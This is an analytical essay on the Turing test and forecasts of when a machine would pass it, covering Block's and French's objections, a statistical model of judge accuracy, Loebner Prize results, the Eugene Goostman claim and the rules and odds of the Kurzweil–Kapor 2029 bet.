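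In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, published in December 2012, French wrote that a machine able to pass would "probably never" exist, because thousands of odd facts about human bodies and minds could make it fail. His reason had changed since 1990, when he thought a machine without human experience could not acquire human associations. He now thought it could acquire many of them, but that a judge would always find something missing from the data.

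Language models learn to predict text that people have written, and that text is full of what people think about names, smells and piles of leaves. People had to live through these things to write about them, but a model can learn the associations from the text. French's premise that a machine would need the experiences itself therefore fails for associations that people regularly put into words. It is more plausible for things they rarely describe, such as exactly how a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels, or for a bodily experiment that a judge invents on the day. Published questions are less useful because their answers may be in the training text. French's argument can't settle whether enough good new questions remain, so this has to be tested by experiment.

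### Block's stored conversations

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that a machine could pass without being intelligent, which Dennett and French both thought impossible. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of a fixed length, such as an hour. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and types the next line, so it would pass just by looking things up. For Block, intelligence depends on how something produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Copeland notes in his introduction to Turing's paper that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had made much the same objection in 1956.

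The usual objection to Block's machine is that its table would be impossibly large, and this matters to forecasts even though Block was not making one. If the judge had only 1,000 sensible things to say after each reply, the table would need a thousand entries for one exchange, a million for two and a trillion for four. After 27 exchanges it would need 10⁸¹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰. Real judges have far more than 1,000 options, so the table would reach this limit sooner. Restricting the topic reduces the options and postpones the limit. A machine using stored replies might therefore pass a short or narrow test, but it has no realistic chance of passing a long open-ended one.

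IEEE Spectrum finds this answer in the 1952 exchange about how long a full analysis of chess would take. But a program could search a sorted table of conversations fairly quickly, much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary, so the real obstacles are writing and storing the table. Copeland more cautiously treats the exchange as a hint of how Turing might have replied. He adds that Block's machine shows only that an unthinking machine could pass in some possible world with room for the table. Turing wasn't defining thought, so he needed his test to be reliable only in the actual world.

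The computer scientist Stuart Shieber made this reply more precise. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) treats the test as an interactive proof to resolve the conflict between Dennett's confidence in the test and the philosophers' objections to it. In theoretical computer science, an interactive proof lets someone check a claim that they could not verify alone. The checker asks the claimant randomly chosen questions, each of which has some chance of exposing a false claim. Asking more questions can make the risk of error as small as the checker likes, though it never gives logical certainty.

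Suppose a machine's table covers 90 per cent of what the judge might say at each turn. If the judge chooses 50 remarks independently, the probability that the machine has an answer to all of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. The judge will almost always catch it after exploring only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations. Since no physical machine has room for a nearly complete table, one that keeps passing is almost certainly producing its answers in a way that needs less storage. Shieber accepts that Block is right about strict logical proof, but thinks the remaining doubt is too small to matter in practice.

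The size of the table implies that a machine that looks up its replies in one would never pass a long test. This doesn't apply to a program that works out replies to remarks it hasn't met before, as language models do. The argument explains why early chatbots with prepared answers could do better in short contests than in long conversations, but it gives no reason to expect a long delay once programs can generalise.

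### How evidence adds up over a conversation

A single reply is rarely enough to identify a machine, so the judge usually has to weigh many small impressions, for example that a reply is a little too polite or slightly off the point. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, is a simple way to model this. Its measure d′ ("d prime") is the difference between the average impressions that the human and the machine make, divided by the standard deviation of those impressions.

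Suppose that the judge puts each question to both candidates, and that each such exchange provides independent evidence of strength d′ = 0.1. The judge adds up the impressions and chooses the candidate with the more human total. After n exchanges, the two totals differ on average by n × d′, and the standard deviation of that difference is √(2n). Dividing one by the other gives the judge's accuracy:

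accuracy = Φ(d′ × √n / √2)

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value.

The times below assume the typing pace used earlier for Turing's sonnet conversation, at which a judge could ask each candidate four such questions in five minutes. The last column is for slightly correlated exchanges.

| Questions to each candidate | Time | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy with correlation of 0.05 |
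|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 minutes | 56% | 55% |
| 55 | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 70% | 61% |
| 100 | about 2 hours | 76% | 61% |
| 400 | over 8 hours | 92% | 62% |

If each exchange provides independent evidence, the same machine facing the same judge easily meets Turing's 70 per cent mark at five minutes, only just meets it after about 55 exchanges, and fails it at two hours. A better judge can make up for a shorter test, because doubling d′ has the same effect as quadrupling the number of exchanges. If d′ were 0.2, the judge would reach 70 per cent after 14 exchanges.

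This model is an illustration. The value of 0.1 is invented, and the assumption of independence is the model's weakest part. A human foil who seems stiff in the first answer will probably seem stiff in the tenth, so later answers repeat a misleading impression instead of correcting it. The last column of the table shows that with a correlation of only 0.05 between the impressions a candidate makes in any two exchanges, accuracy levels off at about 62 per cent, so the judge never reaches 70 per cent however long the conversation lasts.

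Other errors have the opposite effect. A judge who asks follow-up questions may catch the machine in a contradiction, which is stronger evidence than several unrelated answers. A single absurd reply can also give the machine away. More conversation helps only if the judge interprets the evidence correctly. Judges who are wrong as consistently as those who faced GPT-4.5 have a negative d′ in the model, and more exchanges would make them less accurate.

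Recent results with AI judges suggest that a judge's skill matters at least as much as the length of the conversation. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026), language models judged whether they were talking to a copy of themselves or to a different model imitating them. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Claude was right 40 per cent of the time after one turn and 90 per cent after three or more. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, was almost always fooled by Gemini, even with eight turns. Claude's improvement came early and then stopped, which doesn't fit the steady growth in the independent model. These were small trials in which machines imitated other machines, so they are weak evidence of how fast a human judge would improve. Measuring that would require longer games with human judges.

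### When "later" becomes "never"

The model also gives a rough estimate of the gap between passing the two tests. A machine first meets the 70 per cent mark in a five-minute test when d′ falls to about 0.37, and in a two-hour test when d′ falls to about 0.074, a fifth of that value. If researchers halved d′ every ten years, the second success would come about 23 years after the first. For the gap to be fifty years, each halving would have to take more than two decades. Dennett's argument is consistent with this model, since more knowledge and better use of it should keep reducing d′. His argument gives reason to think the open-ended test is harder, but no particular reason to expect a delay of a century.

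French's argument amounts to saying that d′ can't fall to zero, because a machine will always show some trace of not having lived a human life. If so, a patient enough judge with independent questions and unlimited time would always identify the machine, however small the difference. But most tests have a time limit. If the lowest d′ a machine could reach were 0.02, the judge would still be right only 56 per cent of the time after two hours, and would need about 1,400 questions to each candidate, or some 29 hours, to reach 70 per cent. Such a machine would meet Turing's 70 per cent mark in a two-hour test, even if French were right that it could never pass a test without a time limit.

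## Prize contests as a check on the forecasts

Public imitation tests began nine years before Turing's date of 2000. In November 1991, Boston's Computer Museum hosted the first contest for the Loebner Prize, which Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, had set up. The organisers were "confident" that a system would pass within 10 to 20 years, or by 2011 at the latest. The contest took place every year until 2019, so its results can be used to check both their forecast and Turing's.

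### The restricted contest of 1991

*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, where Shieber served as a referee. The prize committee, chaired by Dennett, believed that no program had the slightest chance in an unrestricted test, so it added two rules. Each program and each human foil would discuss only one topic, and the judges had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The committee found ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computer science, which fits Turing's "average interrogator" well.

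Six programs entered, with topics such as burgundy wines, dry martinis and problems in relationships. Faulty equipment reduced the number of human foils from four to two and caused a delay. The organisers therefore cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven so that reporters could meet their deadlines. Each judge ranked the eight candidates from least to most human, then drew a line between the supposed machines and the supposed people.

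Five of the ten judges mistook Joseph Weintraub's program for a person. The other five programs were mistaken for people only three times in total. Overall, the judges made this mistake in 8 cases out of 60, so they were right about the programs 87 per cent of the time.

Weintraub's topic, "whimsical conversation", was really a style. When his program repeated a judge's words or changed the subject, it therefore seemed to be on topic. Shieber later asked Weintraub how he would identify the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program later repeated it, then asking the same question several times, but the rules prohibited both.

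The scoring also helped the programs. The organisers had told the judges that at least two candidates were human, and exactly two were, so a judge who took one of those two for a machine had to count a machine as human. Three judges mistook a woman whose topic was Shakespeare for a machine, at least one of them because she seemed to know too much about him. The psychologist Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that the instruction could have forced a mistake in only two cases. Even if both involved Weintraub's program, the program would still have deceived three of the ten judges.

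After the first contest, Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test. He apparently stopped when Dennett threatened to sue on the committee's behalf.

### Shieber's criticism and Loebner's reply

Shieber argued that the prize had no clear purpose and had come too early. He compared it with the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which Henry Kremer established in 1959 and Paul MacCready's team won in 1977. Nobody was building such aircraft when Kremer offered the money, but the basic science was well understood, so the task was just beyond what engineers could do.

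Shieber imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight starting in 1492. Someone wins the first contest with springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the aerofoil, so everyone builds bigger springs for the next contest. After 25 years the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress. Epstein had said much the same about AI after the 1991 contest. Shieber thought that researchers had learned a good deal since ELIZA, but that none of it would yet help anyone win. In 1992 the number of programs fell from six to three, and Weintraub won again with the same strategy, this time under the topic "men vs. women".

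Loebner answered in *Why a Loebner Prize* that his main purpose was to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades without trying. He also expected the contest to measure the state of the art. He argued that with a prize every year, researchers would have time for long-term work, and poor early winners would encourage others to enter. As for the springs, he pointed out that research on them might have spared Mozart the sore backside he complained of after riding to Vienna by mail coach in 1781.

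Loebner was right that running the test would teach people about it, since much of what Shieber reported about topics, foils and scoring came to light only because somebody had run one. But an annual prize gives nothing to a researcher in the third year of a ten-year project, so it still encourages quick tricks over basic research. If Shieber is right that progress comes from basic research that doesn't show up in contests, then years of poor results are weak evidence that a pass is far away. The language models that later did well in imitation tests did not develop out of the contest programs, which supports him.

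### Changing rules and unclaimed awards

The organisers lifted the restriction on topics in 1995. Loebner (2003), in *Letters*, called the restriction a "horrible rule" and asked how his contest now differed from the exercise Turing had described. He also said that hosts had been free to run the competition as they saw fit and promptly ignored his suggestions. Because each host could run it differently, the contest was a poor measuring instrument.

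Each year's most human-like program won the bronze medal and usually $2,000 or more, regardless of its quality. According to *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges* (de Aenlle, 2001), the silver medal and $25,000 would go to a program that fooled half the judges in text, while the gold medal and $100,000 also required it to respond with sound and vision. In a 2001 message, *Re: Turing Test question*, Loebner explained that he believed Turing had meant his test to be more general than people recognise. He had wanted to include robotics too, but didn't have the strength to argue for it after the protests over sound and vision.

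To win the silver award, a program had to fool half the judges. When a judge compares one program with one person, this means the judges cannot tell the two apart, so silver was much harder to win than Turing's 70 per cent mark was to meet. Some forecasters later wrote the silver award into their resolution criteria. Nobody ever won silver or gold, so the organisers' 1991 forecast failed by the contest's own standard.

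The length of the conversations and the choice of judges kept changing:

| Contest | Judges | Conversation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 10 members of the public | about 7 minutes on one topic | best program deceived 5 judges |
| 2000 | not recorded | about 15 minutes, with a verdict after 5 | judges 91% accurate after 5 minutes |
| 2003 | 9 | 5 minutes with each candidate | best program scored 1.928 out of 5 |
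| 2004–07 | 4 a year, many of them specialists | over 20 minutes for each pair | top score from any judge fell from 48 in 2004 to 28 in 2006 |
| 2008 | 12 tests per program, some with lay judges | 5 minutes for each pair | best program won 3 of 12 |

The programs' 2003 scores are hard to interpret without the human scores. ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test* reports that the best human foil scored only 3.867 on the same scale, on which 5 meant "definitely human". The winning program, Jabberwock, scored close to "probably a machine", but the judges weren't sure about the people either. At the 2001 contest, one judge wondered whether the human foils were imitating computers. One foil had replied "I need oil" when told that it was making mistakes and asked if it felt all right.

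*2008 Loebner Prize* (Shah, 2009) reports scores for 2004 and 2006 that made the programs seem to be getting worse. Shah attributes the low scores to the longer paired conversations that replaced the five-minute individual ones after 2003. That may explain the low scores, but not the fall from 2004 to 2006, because the contest used pairs in both years. There were only four judges, so a change of panel could have caused the fall. In 2006, Loebner also introduced a system that sent each message to the judge one character at a time.

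With only four judges, a program could also win a silver medal by luck, because it had to deceive just two of them. A program with a 25 per cent chance of deceiving each judge would have done this about 26 per cent of the time. None of the 15 entries in 2004–07 succeeded. If all 15 had been that good, and the results independent, the probability of no silver medal would have been about 1 per cent. Most of the programs were therefore probably much weaker than that, at least against specialists with 20 minutes.

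From 2010 the organisers allowed 25 minutes for each pair. They dropped the imitation test in 2019, when members of the public talked to 17 chatbots, knowing they were chatbots, with no human contestants for comparison. There has been no contest since.

### The forecast at its own date

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, hosted the contest in 2000 to compare Turing's prediction with reality. According to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), the judges talked to six programs and four people. They were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes, compared with Turing's forecast of no more than 70 per cent, and 93 per cent of the time after fifteen.

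It is unclear whether these percentages include verdicts on the four people, three of whom were each mistaken for a computer by at least one judge. If they do, some of the errors were about people, and the programs deceived the judges less than 9 per cent of the time. Either way, the gap is too large to be explained by how leniently or strictly the forecast is read.

The extra ten minutes made little difference. If each exchange had provided independent evidence, an accuracy of 91 per cent after five minutes would have risen to about 99 per cent after fifteen. The judges seem to have decided early, perhaps because the programs were immediately recognisable. One particularly effective question was what the letter M looks like upside down.

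Moor (2001), in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, concluded that the contest had disconfirmed Turing's forecast. He also cited the absence of any serious competitor from AI research. His conclusion needed this second point because a contest only tests the programs that people enter, and Shieber had noted that the first entrants were nearly all amateurs. The 2000 result alone would leave open the possibility that some laboratory had a much better program but no interest in the $2,000 prize. Since nobody knew of such a program, it is fair to count the 1950 forecast as wrong for its target date, at least as a forecast of what people would have built.

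Moor told The Dartmouth that it would be "a long, long time" before any program fooled someone after five minutes of conversation. Taken literally, his forecast failed about three years later. Shah reports that one judge in 2003 rated Jabberwock "probably a human" after a five-minute conversation. People can easily underestimate how often a weak program will deceive somebody, so a forecast about a single judge is a poor guide to how well programs do on average.

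### Elbot in 2008

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, and Huma Shah ran the 2008 contest at the University of Reading. *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence* (Shah, 2009) lists testing Turing's forecast as one of their three aims. They believed programs weren't ready for conversations of more than 20 minutes, so they went back to five minutes, which each judge had to split between a program and a person.

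More than a hundred preliminary judges, aged 8 to 64, chose the finalists from 13 programs. Their questions show what the programs could do more clearly than the final scores do. One program invited its judge to ask which was larger, an orange or the moon. The judge asked the same question about a house and a mouse, and the program failed. Scott Jensen, another preliminary judge, told all 11 of the web-based programs that his car was red and asked them what colour it was. Three answered correctly, and only Eugene Goostman answered correctly again when he repeated the question later.

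Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?* reports that a program called Elbot deceived three out of 12 judges in the final, or 25 per cent, and calls this the closest that programs had come to Turing's forecast. One more mistake by a judge would have taken Elbot to 33 per cent. With 12 games, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its underlying win rate runs from about 5 to 57 per cent, so Elbot could be a program that almost never deceives anyone or one that judges can't distinguish from a person.

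At least one of Elbot's three successes was also partly due to the human foil. A journalist from *The Times* compared Elbot with a woman who was not a native English speaker and took her for the machine. He made the same mistake when he compared her with Eugene Goostman, which gave that program its only success of the day. Turing didn't require the foil to be a native speaker, but this one pairing accounts for a third of Elbot's score.

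Soon after the contest, Shah wrote that she would probably bet on a program reaching 30 per cent in four or five years under exactly the same rules. This modest forecast with clear conditions turned out to be about right.

### How 30 per cent became a pass mark

Turing gave no percentage for passing his test, and scholars still disagree about whether his forecast implies one. Contest organisers needed a number, and the forecast contained the only one he had published. Reports of the contests then began to present it as a rule. ZDNet described the Loebner Prize in 2003 as based on Turing's prediction. By 2008, The Kurzweil Library's *Turing test winner fools 25 percent of human judges* carried an announcement of a "30% Turing Test threshold" that Turing had supposedly set in 1950. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*, call the same figure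 his "pass rate". *AISB Symposium on the Turing Test*, a report on a meeting held alongside the 2008 contest, explicitly attributes the criterion of success to the prediction.

The Loebner Prize rules never adopted the 30 per cent threshold. TechNewsWorld reported that a program must convince 30 per cent of the judges to pass the Turing test and half of them to win silver, the contest's award for passing. A program that convinced at least 30 per cent but fewer than half would therefore have passed the test without winning silver.

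The lower mark was attractive because a program might reach it, and it sounded authoritative because the figure was Turing's. Even Shieber wrote in 1994 that Turing predicted computers would pass "at a reasonably sophisticated level" by 2000, and gave the 70 per cent figure as the details of that prediction. He later distinguished much more sharply between the forecast and the test.

### Eugene Goostman and the claim of 2014

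Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had come second in three Loebner contests, by Shah's count. *Chatbot Eugene put to Turing test wins first prize* (Owano, 2012) reports that it won a separate contest at Bletchley Park with 30 judges. In June 2014, it deceived 33 per cent of the judges in a contest that Warwick organised at the Royal Society in London, which would be 10 on a panel of 30. Warwick declared that a machine had passed Turing's test "for the first time".

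Goostman wasn't the first program to pass by that standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Weintraub's program deceived half its judges in 1991, and that the chatbot Cleverbot did better in a 2011 demonstration. The 1991 contest restricted the topics, which is a good reason to discount its result, but Goostman's persona also restricted the conversation.

Shieber gave the fullest objections in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014). He held that a machine passes only if judges cannot tell it from a human, and the judges had identified this one correctly almost 70 per cent of the time. The conversations were also very short. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist and one of the judges, told him that judges held two conversations at once in the five minutes and that the system often responded slowly. Hunsberger estimated that a judge might manage only four or five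 exchanges with each candidate.

The contest included no man–woman games, so nobody could apply Copeland's standard to it. Goostman also did not face anything like the two-hour interviews in Ray Kurzweil's wager with Mitchell Kapor.

Shieber's suggestion that ELIZA had arguably fulfilled Turing's 1950 forecast decades early is unconvincing, because the people ELIZA impressed weren't judging a test. In the 2014 contest, a third of the judges chose wrongly, so the contest matches Turing's forecast more closely than it matches his test. The organisers would have had a better case if they had claimed only that the forecast had come true 14 years late.

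Even that claim would have been weakly supported. If 10 of 30 judges were wrong, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Goostman's win rate runs from about 17 to 53 per cent. A program with a true rate of 25 per cent, the same as Elbot's score, would deceive at least 10 of 30 judges about one time in five. Programmers had been entering such programs in contests for more than two decades, so one was likely to pass 30 per cent by luck eventually.

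The choice of judges probably mattered more than luck. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a conversation in which he asked Goostman whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. The program replied that it couldn't make a choice right now. When he asked how many legs a camel has, and then an ant, it answered "Something between 2 and 4" both times.

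## The Kurzweil–Kapor bet on a two-hour test by 2029

In 2002, Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer on technology, bet Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur behind the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet, that a machine would pass the test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) states that $20,000 will go to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, which was meant to be the first in its series of long-term wagers. Kurzweil rejected the 2014 claim that Eugene Goostman had passed, although he had bet on a machine passing.

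*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the full rules, which Kurzweil prepared in consultation with Kapor. A machine has until the end of 2029 to pass. The judges may question each candidate about anything for two hours, which makes this much closer to an open-ended test than any of the prize contests. If it counts as a test with no questions barred, a win for Kurzweil would come more than two decades before Turing's hundred years are up.

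### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil's first forecast was much vaguer. In the section *Passing the Turing Test* of his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he distinguished four levels of success. At level 1, programs match people in narrow fields such as chess or diagnosis, and at level 2 people routinely rely on them. At level 3, a machine arguably passes the full test but critics dispute the method. At level 4, no reasonable person familiar with the field doubts that machines can pass. He expected reports of level 3 in the first decade of the 2000s, followed by several decades of controversy, and put level 4 between 2020 and 2070.

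Kurzweil's description of level 3 has held up well. He imagined a news report in which critics complain that the judge knew little about AI and had too little time, which is close to what Shieber wrote about Goostman. The claim that Goostman had passed came four years after the decade Kurzweil had named. He also thought the technology of 1990 could almost fool judges who were naive enough and had little time, and a year later half the judges at the first Loebner contest were fooled. He was less accurate about Turing's forecast for 2000, which he took to mean level 4 rather than a short game with an average judge.

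By 1999, Kurzweil had narrowed the fifty-year range to a single date, forecasting that a machine would pass by 2029. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he dates this forecast to his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The date may have come from his expectation, reported in a 1999 interview in The Christian Science Monitor, *'Human' machines*, that by 2029 people would be able to scan a brain and re-create its processes in a computer. His 2005 book put the passing of the Turing test at the end of the 2020s, in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

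Kurzweil later made his record look more consistent than it was. In a Wired interview by Thompson (2017), *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders, and artificial intelligence ethics*, he recalled that his first book had given a range from the early 2020s to the late 2030s. The book's upper limit was 2070, and its chronology, which Kurzweil Technologies reproduced online, has the same dates. He has kept to 2029 since 1999, though, and repeated it in the 2024 book. He also told Thompson, again from memory, that experts had moved towards his view. Their consensus was hundreds of years at a Stanford conference around 1999, and 20 or 30 years at a 2017 meeting.

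### Kurzweil's case

Kurzweil divided the problem into hardware and software. For the hardware, he estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying its neurons by their connections and the signals each connection handles per second:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 signals a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

Kurzweil expected conventional silicon chips to reach this figure before 2020. He argued that computing power had grown exponentially through five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and that three-dimensional chips would take over when transistors could shrink no further.

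Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Scientists had already modelled about two dozen of its several hundred regions, he wrote, and scanning was improving exponentially. He expected researchers to understand the brain's principles of operation "well within thirty years", which left little margin in a bet with 27 years to run. The genome holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information once repetition is removed, so he thought the brain's initial design must be simple enough for engineers to manage. A machine built on that design would then have to be educated, and he thought that once it had mastered basic language, it could rapidly read all human literature and millions of websites.

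Some of Kurzweil's arithmetic was generous. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), he claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the next thirty years would bring 140 years of progress at the 2002 rate. That total counts each decade at the rate reached only at its end (20 + 40 + 80). If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about 100. He also said that the power of information technologies was doubling every year, which would mean an increase of about 134 million times over 27 years. In 2024, he gave the doubling time for computing per dollar as about sixteen months, which would mean an increase of about 1.2 million times over the same period, a hundredth as much.

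That discrepancy matters less because the machines that now do well in imitation tests are language models, which learn from text and were not built by copying the brain. Kurzweil foresaw machines reading everything people had written, but he expected reverse-engineering to first produce a machine that could understand it. He may still be right about the date, even though he was largely wrong about the method.

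### Kapor's case

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued that people have bodies, perceive and act on their environment, feel emotions that shape what they can think, and are conscious, while computers lack all of this. Kapor concluded that a computer could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it" who asked about human experience.

Kapor also doubted that a machine could get the knowledge it needed from scanned books, which he took to be Kurzweil's plan. He thought people learn mainly from experience and never write down most of what they know about bodies, perception and emotion. He argued that a machine that learned only from books would resemble an idiot savant, and that the judge would catch it by finding what it did not know. French had argued in 1990 that certain questions would expose a machine that had not lived a human life.

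Kurzweil called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines would have bodies, real or virtual, and would learn by dealing with people directly. He thereby conceded that text alone would not be enough.

Kapor's argument has the same weakness as French's, though Kurzweil did not raise it. Kapor wrote that people "can and do speak" of their experiences in many meaningful ways, but a machine can learn whatever they also put in writing. Knowledge that nobody can put into words doesn't help the human foil, who also has to type answers. Kapor's side of the bet therefore depends on whether a determined judge can find enough things in two hours that people could describe but rarely do.

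Kurzweil and Kapor were partly arguing about different things when they debated emotion and consciousness. Kurzweil correctly pointed out that the bet's test measures performance, so a machine needs to respond convincingly to emotion whether or not it feels any. But Kapor also doubted that a machine could respond that way without feeling emotion. Kurzweil answered that emotion comes from a biological system that people can study and model. In 2002 neither man could show that he was right.

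Kapor also pointed out that AI researchers had promised too much since the 1950s, and that investors had lost money in the 1980s on expert systems, which apply specialists' rules and break down outside a narrow field. Kurzweil agreed about expert systems but said that his machines would work differently. Kapor thought that scientists would eventually stop comparing the brain to a computer, as they had abandoned earlier metaphors. His examples were the brain as a telephone switchboard and the heart as a pump, though the second is a poor example because the heart is a pump.

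Kurzweil described two ways in which the test requires more than human intelligence. The machine has to invent a life and keep the story consistent, while the human foils can tell the truth. In 2024 he added that the machine must also hide its abilities, because instantly solving any mathematical problem would give it away. Turing had made the same point about arithmetic.

### The rules

A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or name someone to serve in their place, and those two members choose a third with a "middle ground" position. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses the third member. The committee appoints three judges and three human foils, whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation.

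In each trial, every judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours each, which takes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in total. A session has at least three trials. At the typing pace used earlier, two hours would produce nearly 5,000 words of conversation with one candidate, compared with about 100 words with each candidate in a five-minute test split between two.

Judges and foils must be people whose intelligence is not enhanced by machines, including external computers, so a judge presumably could not run the answers through detection software. The computer may use any non-biological technology, and the rules do not prevent its designers from giving it a persona prompt. All candidates may invent their life stories.

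Kapor wanted a smart judge who would try to expose the machine, and Kurzweil assumed a competent one. But they left the choice to the committee's "best judgment" and did not require expertise, so the judges could be informed and adversarial, or they could be intelligent lay people. In a two-hour interview, the choice of judges might matter more than anything else in the rules.

### Scoring a trial

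After the interviews, each judge decides whether each candidate is human or a machine and ranks all four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes if at least two of the three judges call it human and its median rank equals or exceeds that of at least two of the three foils.

Suppose the judges return these ranks and verdicts:

| | Computer | Foil A | Foil B | Foil C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
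| Judge 1 | 3, human | 4, human | 2, human | 1, machine |
| Judge 2 | 2, human | 3, human | 4, human | 1, machine |
| Judge 3 | 1, machine | 2, human | 3, human | 4, human |
| Median rank | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Two judges called the computer human, so it meets the first condition. Its median rank of 2 is higher than only Foil C's, so it fails the second condition and therefore the trial, even though two of the three judges mistook the same person for the machine.

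If Judge 2 had ranked the computer third and Foil A second, the computer's median rank would rise to 3 and Foil A's would fall to 2. The computer would then tie with Foil B, beat the other two foils, and pass. The result of 24 hours of interviews can therefore depend on how one judge ranks two candidates that the judge considers human.

### Why a perfect imitator often fails

Even a computer that no judge could distinguish from a person would have only an exactly one-half chance of meeting the rank condition, assuming no median ranks are equal. It would be one of four equivalent candidates, each equally likely to finish first, second, third or last by median rank, and it would have to finish first or second to match or beat two foils.

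A tie between medians counts in the computer's favour, so if the three judges rank the candidates independently and at random, its chance of passing rises to 9/16, or about 56 per cent. If the committee secretly entered a person as the computer, that person would therefore fail about 44 per cent of the time.

A perfect imitator is indistinguishable from a person by definition, but a machine has to seem more human than most people to pass the bet's rank condition dependably. That is not impossible, since GPT-4.5 beat real people in most of its five-minute games. A machine that could keep this up for two hours would do better than a perfect imitator, but the five-minute results don't show whether any machine can.

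If each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, any computer that meets the rank condition also meets the first condition, because a computer that two judges rank last has a median rank of 1 and can't match two foils. But judges may call as many candidates machines as they like. A panel suspicious enough to reject half of all real people would also reject a perfect imitator half the time on the first condition alone.

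### Three trials and no rule for combining them

Kurzweil and Kapor required at least three trials in a session but did not specify how many the computer must pass. The table gives the chance of passing a session of three trials under three possible rules. The second machine is hypothetical, and each judge ranks it last half the time, twice as often as chance. Both columns assume that judges and trials are independent, that judges call only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, and that ranks are otherwise random.

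| Trials the computer must pass | Perfect imitator | Machine that each judge ranks last half the time |
|---|---|---|
| any one of three | 92% | 66% |
| two of three | 59% | 22% |
| all three | 18% | 3% |

Kurzweil would probably win under the first rule even if judges could clearly distinguish the machine from people, and would probably lose under the last rule even if the machine were a perfect imitator. The trials may also not be independent, since the rules mention only three judges and three foils, who might serve in every trial.

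The committee could fill this gap, because it writes the detailed procedures. Kurzweil and Kapor can also amend the general rules together if they find those rules inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent. Settling the question before a session would be much better than settling it afterward, when each side will know which answer helps it win.

### Who may call a session, and where the bet stands

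Kurzweil or his designee, any other committee member, or the Long Now Foundation may call a test session, and whoever calls it chooses the computer. A committee member who calls a session before the final one in 2029 must provide or raise the money for it. The foundation need not hold more than two sessions before the final one. The rules exempt committee members from paying for the final session but don't specify who must pay.

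A failed session does not end the bet, so extra attempts can only help Kurzweil. If a session requires two passes out of three, a perfect imitator would have a 59 per cent chance of passing one session and about a 93 per cent chance of passing at least one of three. For the weaker machine in the table, the chance would rise from 22 to about 52 per cent. Kapor has little reason to call a session, because he wins if no machine has passed by the end of 2029. He would also win if a capable machine existed but nobody had arranged and paid for the test.

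For the same reason, a published experiment with language models can't settle the bet. After the Goostman contest, Kurzweil expected a long period of doubtful claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Ten years later he called the bet's rules much more difficult than other interpretations of the test. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett (2020) asked whether a machine would pass under those rules, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. The question was still open in October 2025, and forecasters put the probability at 85 per cent. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* will count a win only if the Long Now Foundation announces it.

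### What the bet reveals about likelihood

A bet at even stakes shows very little about how likely each bettor thought the outcome was. If Kurzweil and Kapor each put up half the money and cared only about the payout, Kurzweil must have thought a pass more likely than not, and Kapor must have thought the opposite. The bet would look the same whether they put the chance of a pass at 95 and 5 per cent, respectively, or at 55 and 45 per cent.

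How the foundation handles the money complicates this further. Baer, Baker and colleagues explain in *Wanna Bet?* that it invests the stakes for the life of the bet and keeps half the growth to cover its costs. Suppose each man put in $10,000 and the investments earn 5 per cent a year for 27 years. Either could have invested his own $10,000 and given his charity about $37,300 at the end. If the foundation takes its half of the growth at the end, the winner's charity would receive about $47,300 and the loser's would receive nothing. A man who wanted only to help his own charity should therefore have bet only if he was at least 79 per cent sure of winning (37,300 ÷ 47,300). If the foundation takes its half every year, he should have been about 96 per cent sure.

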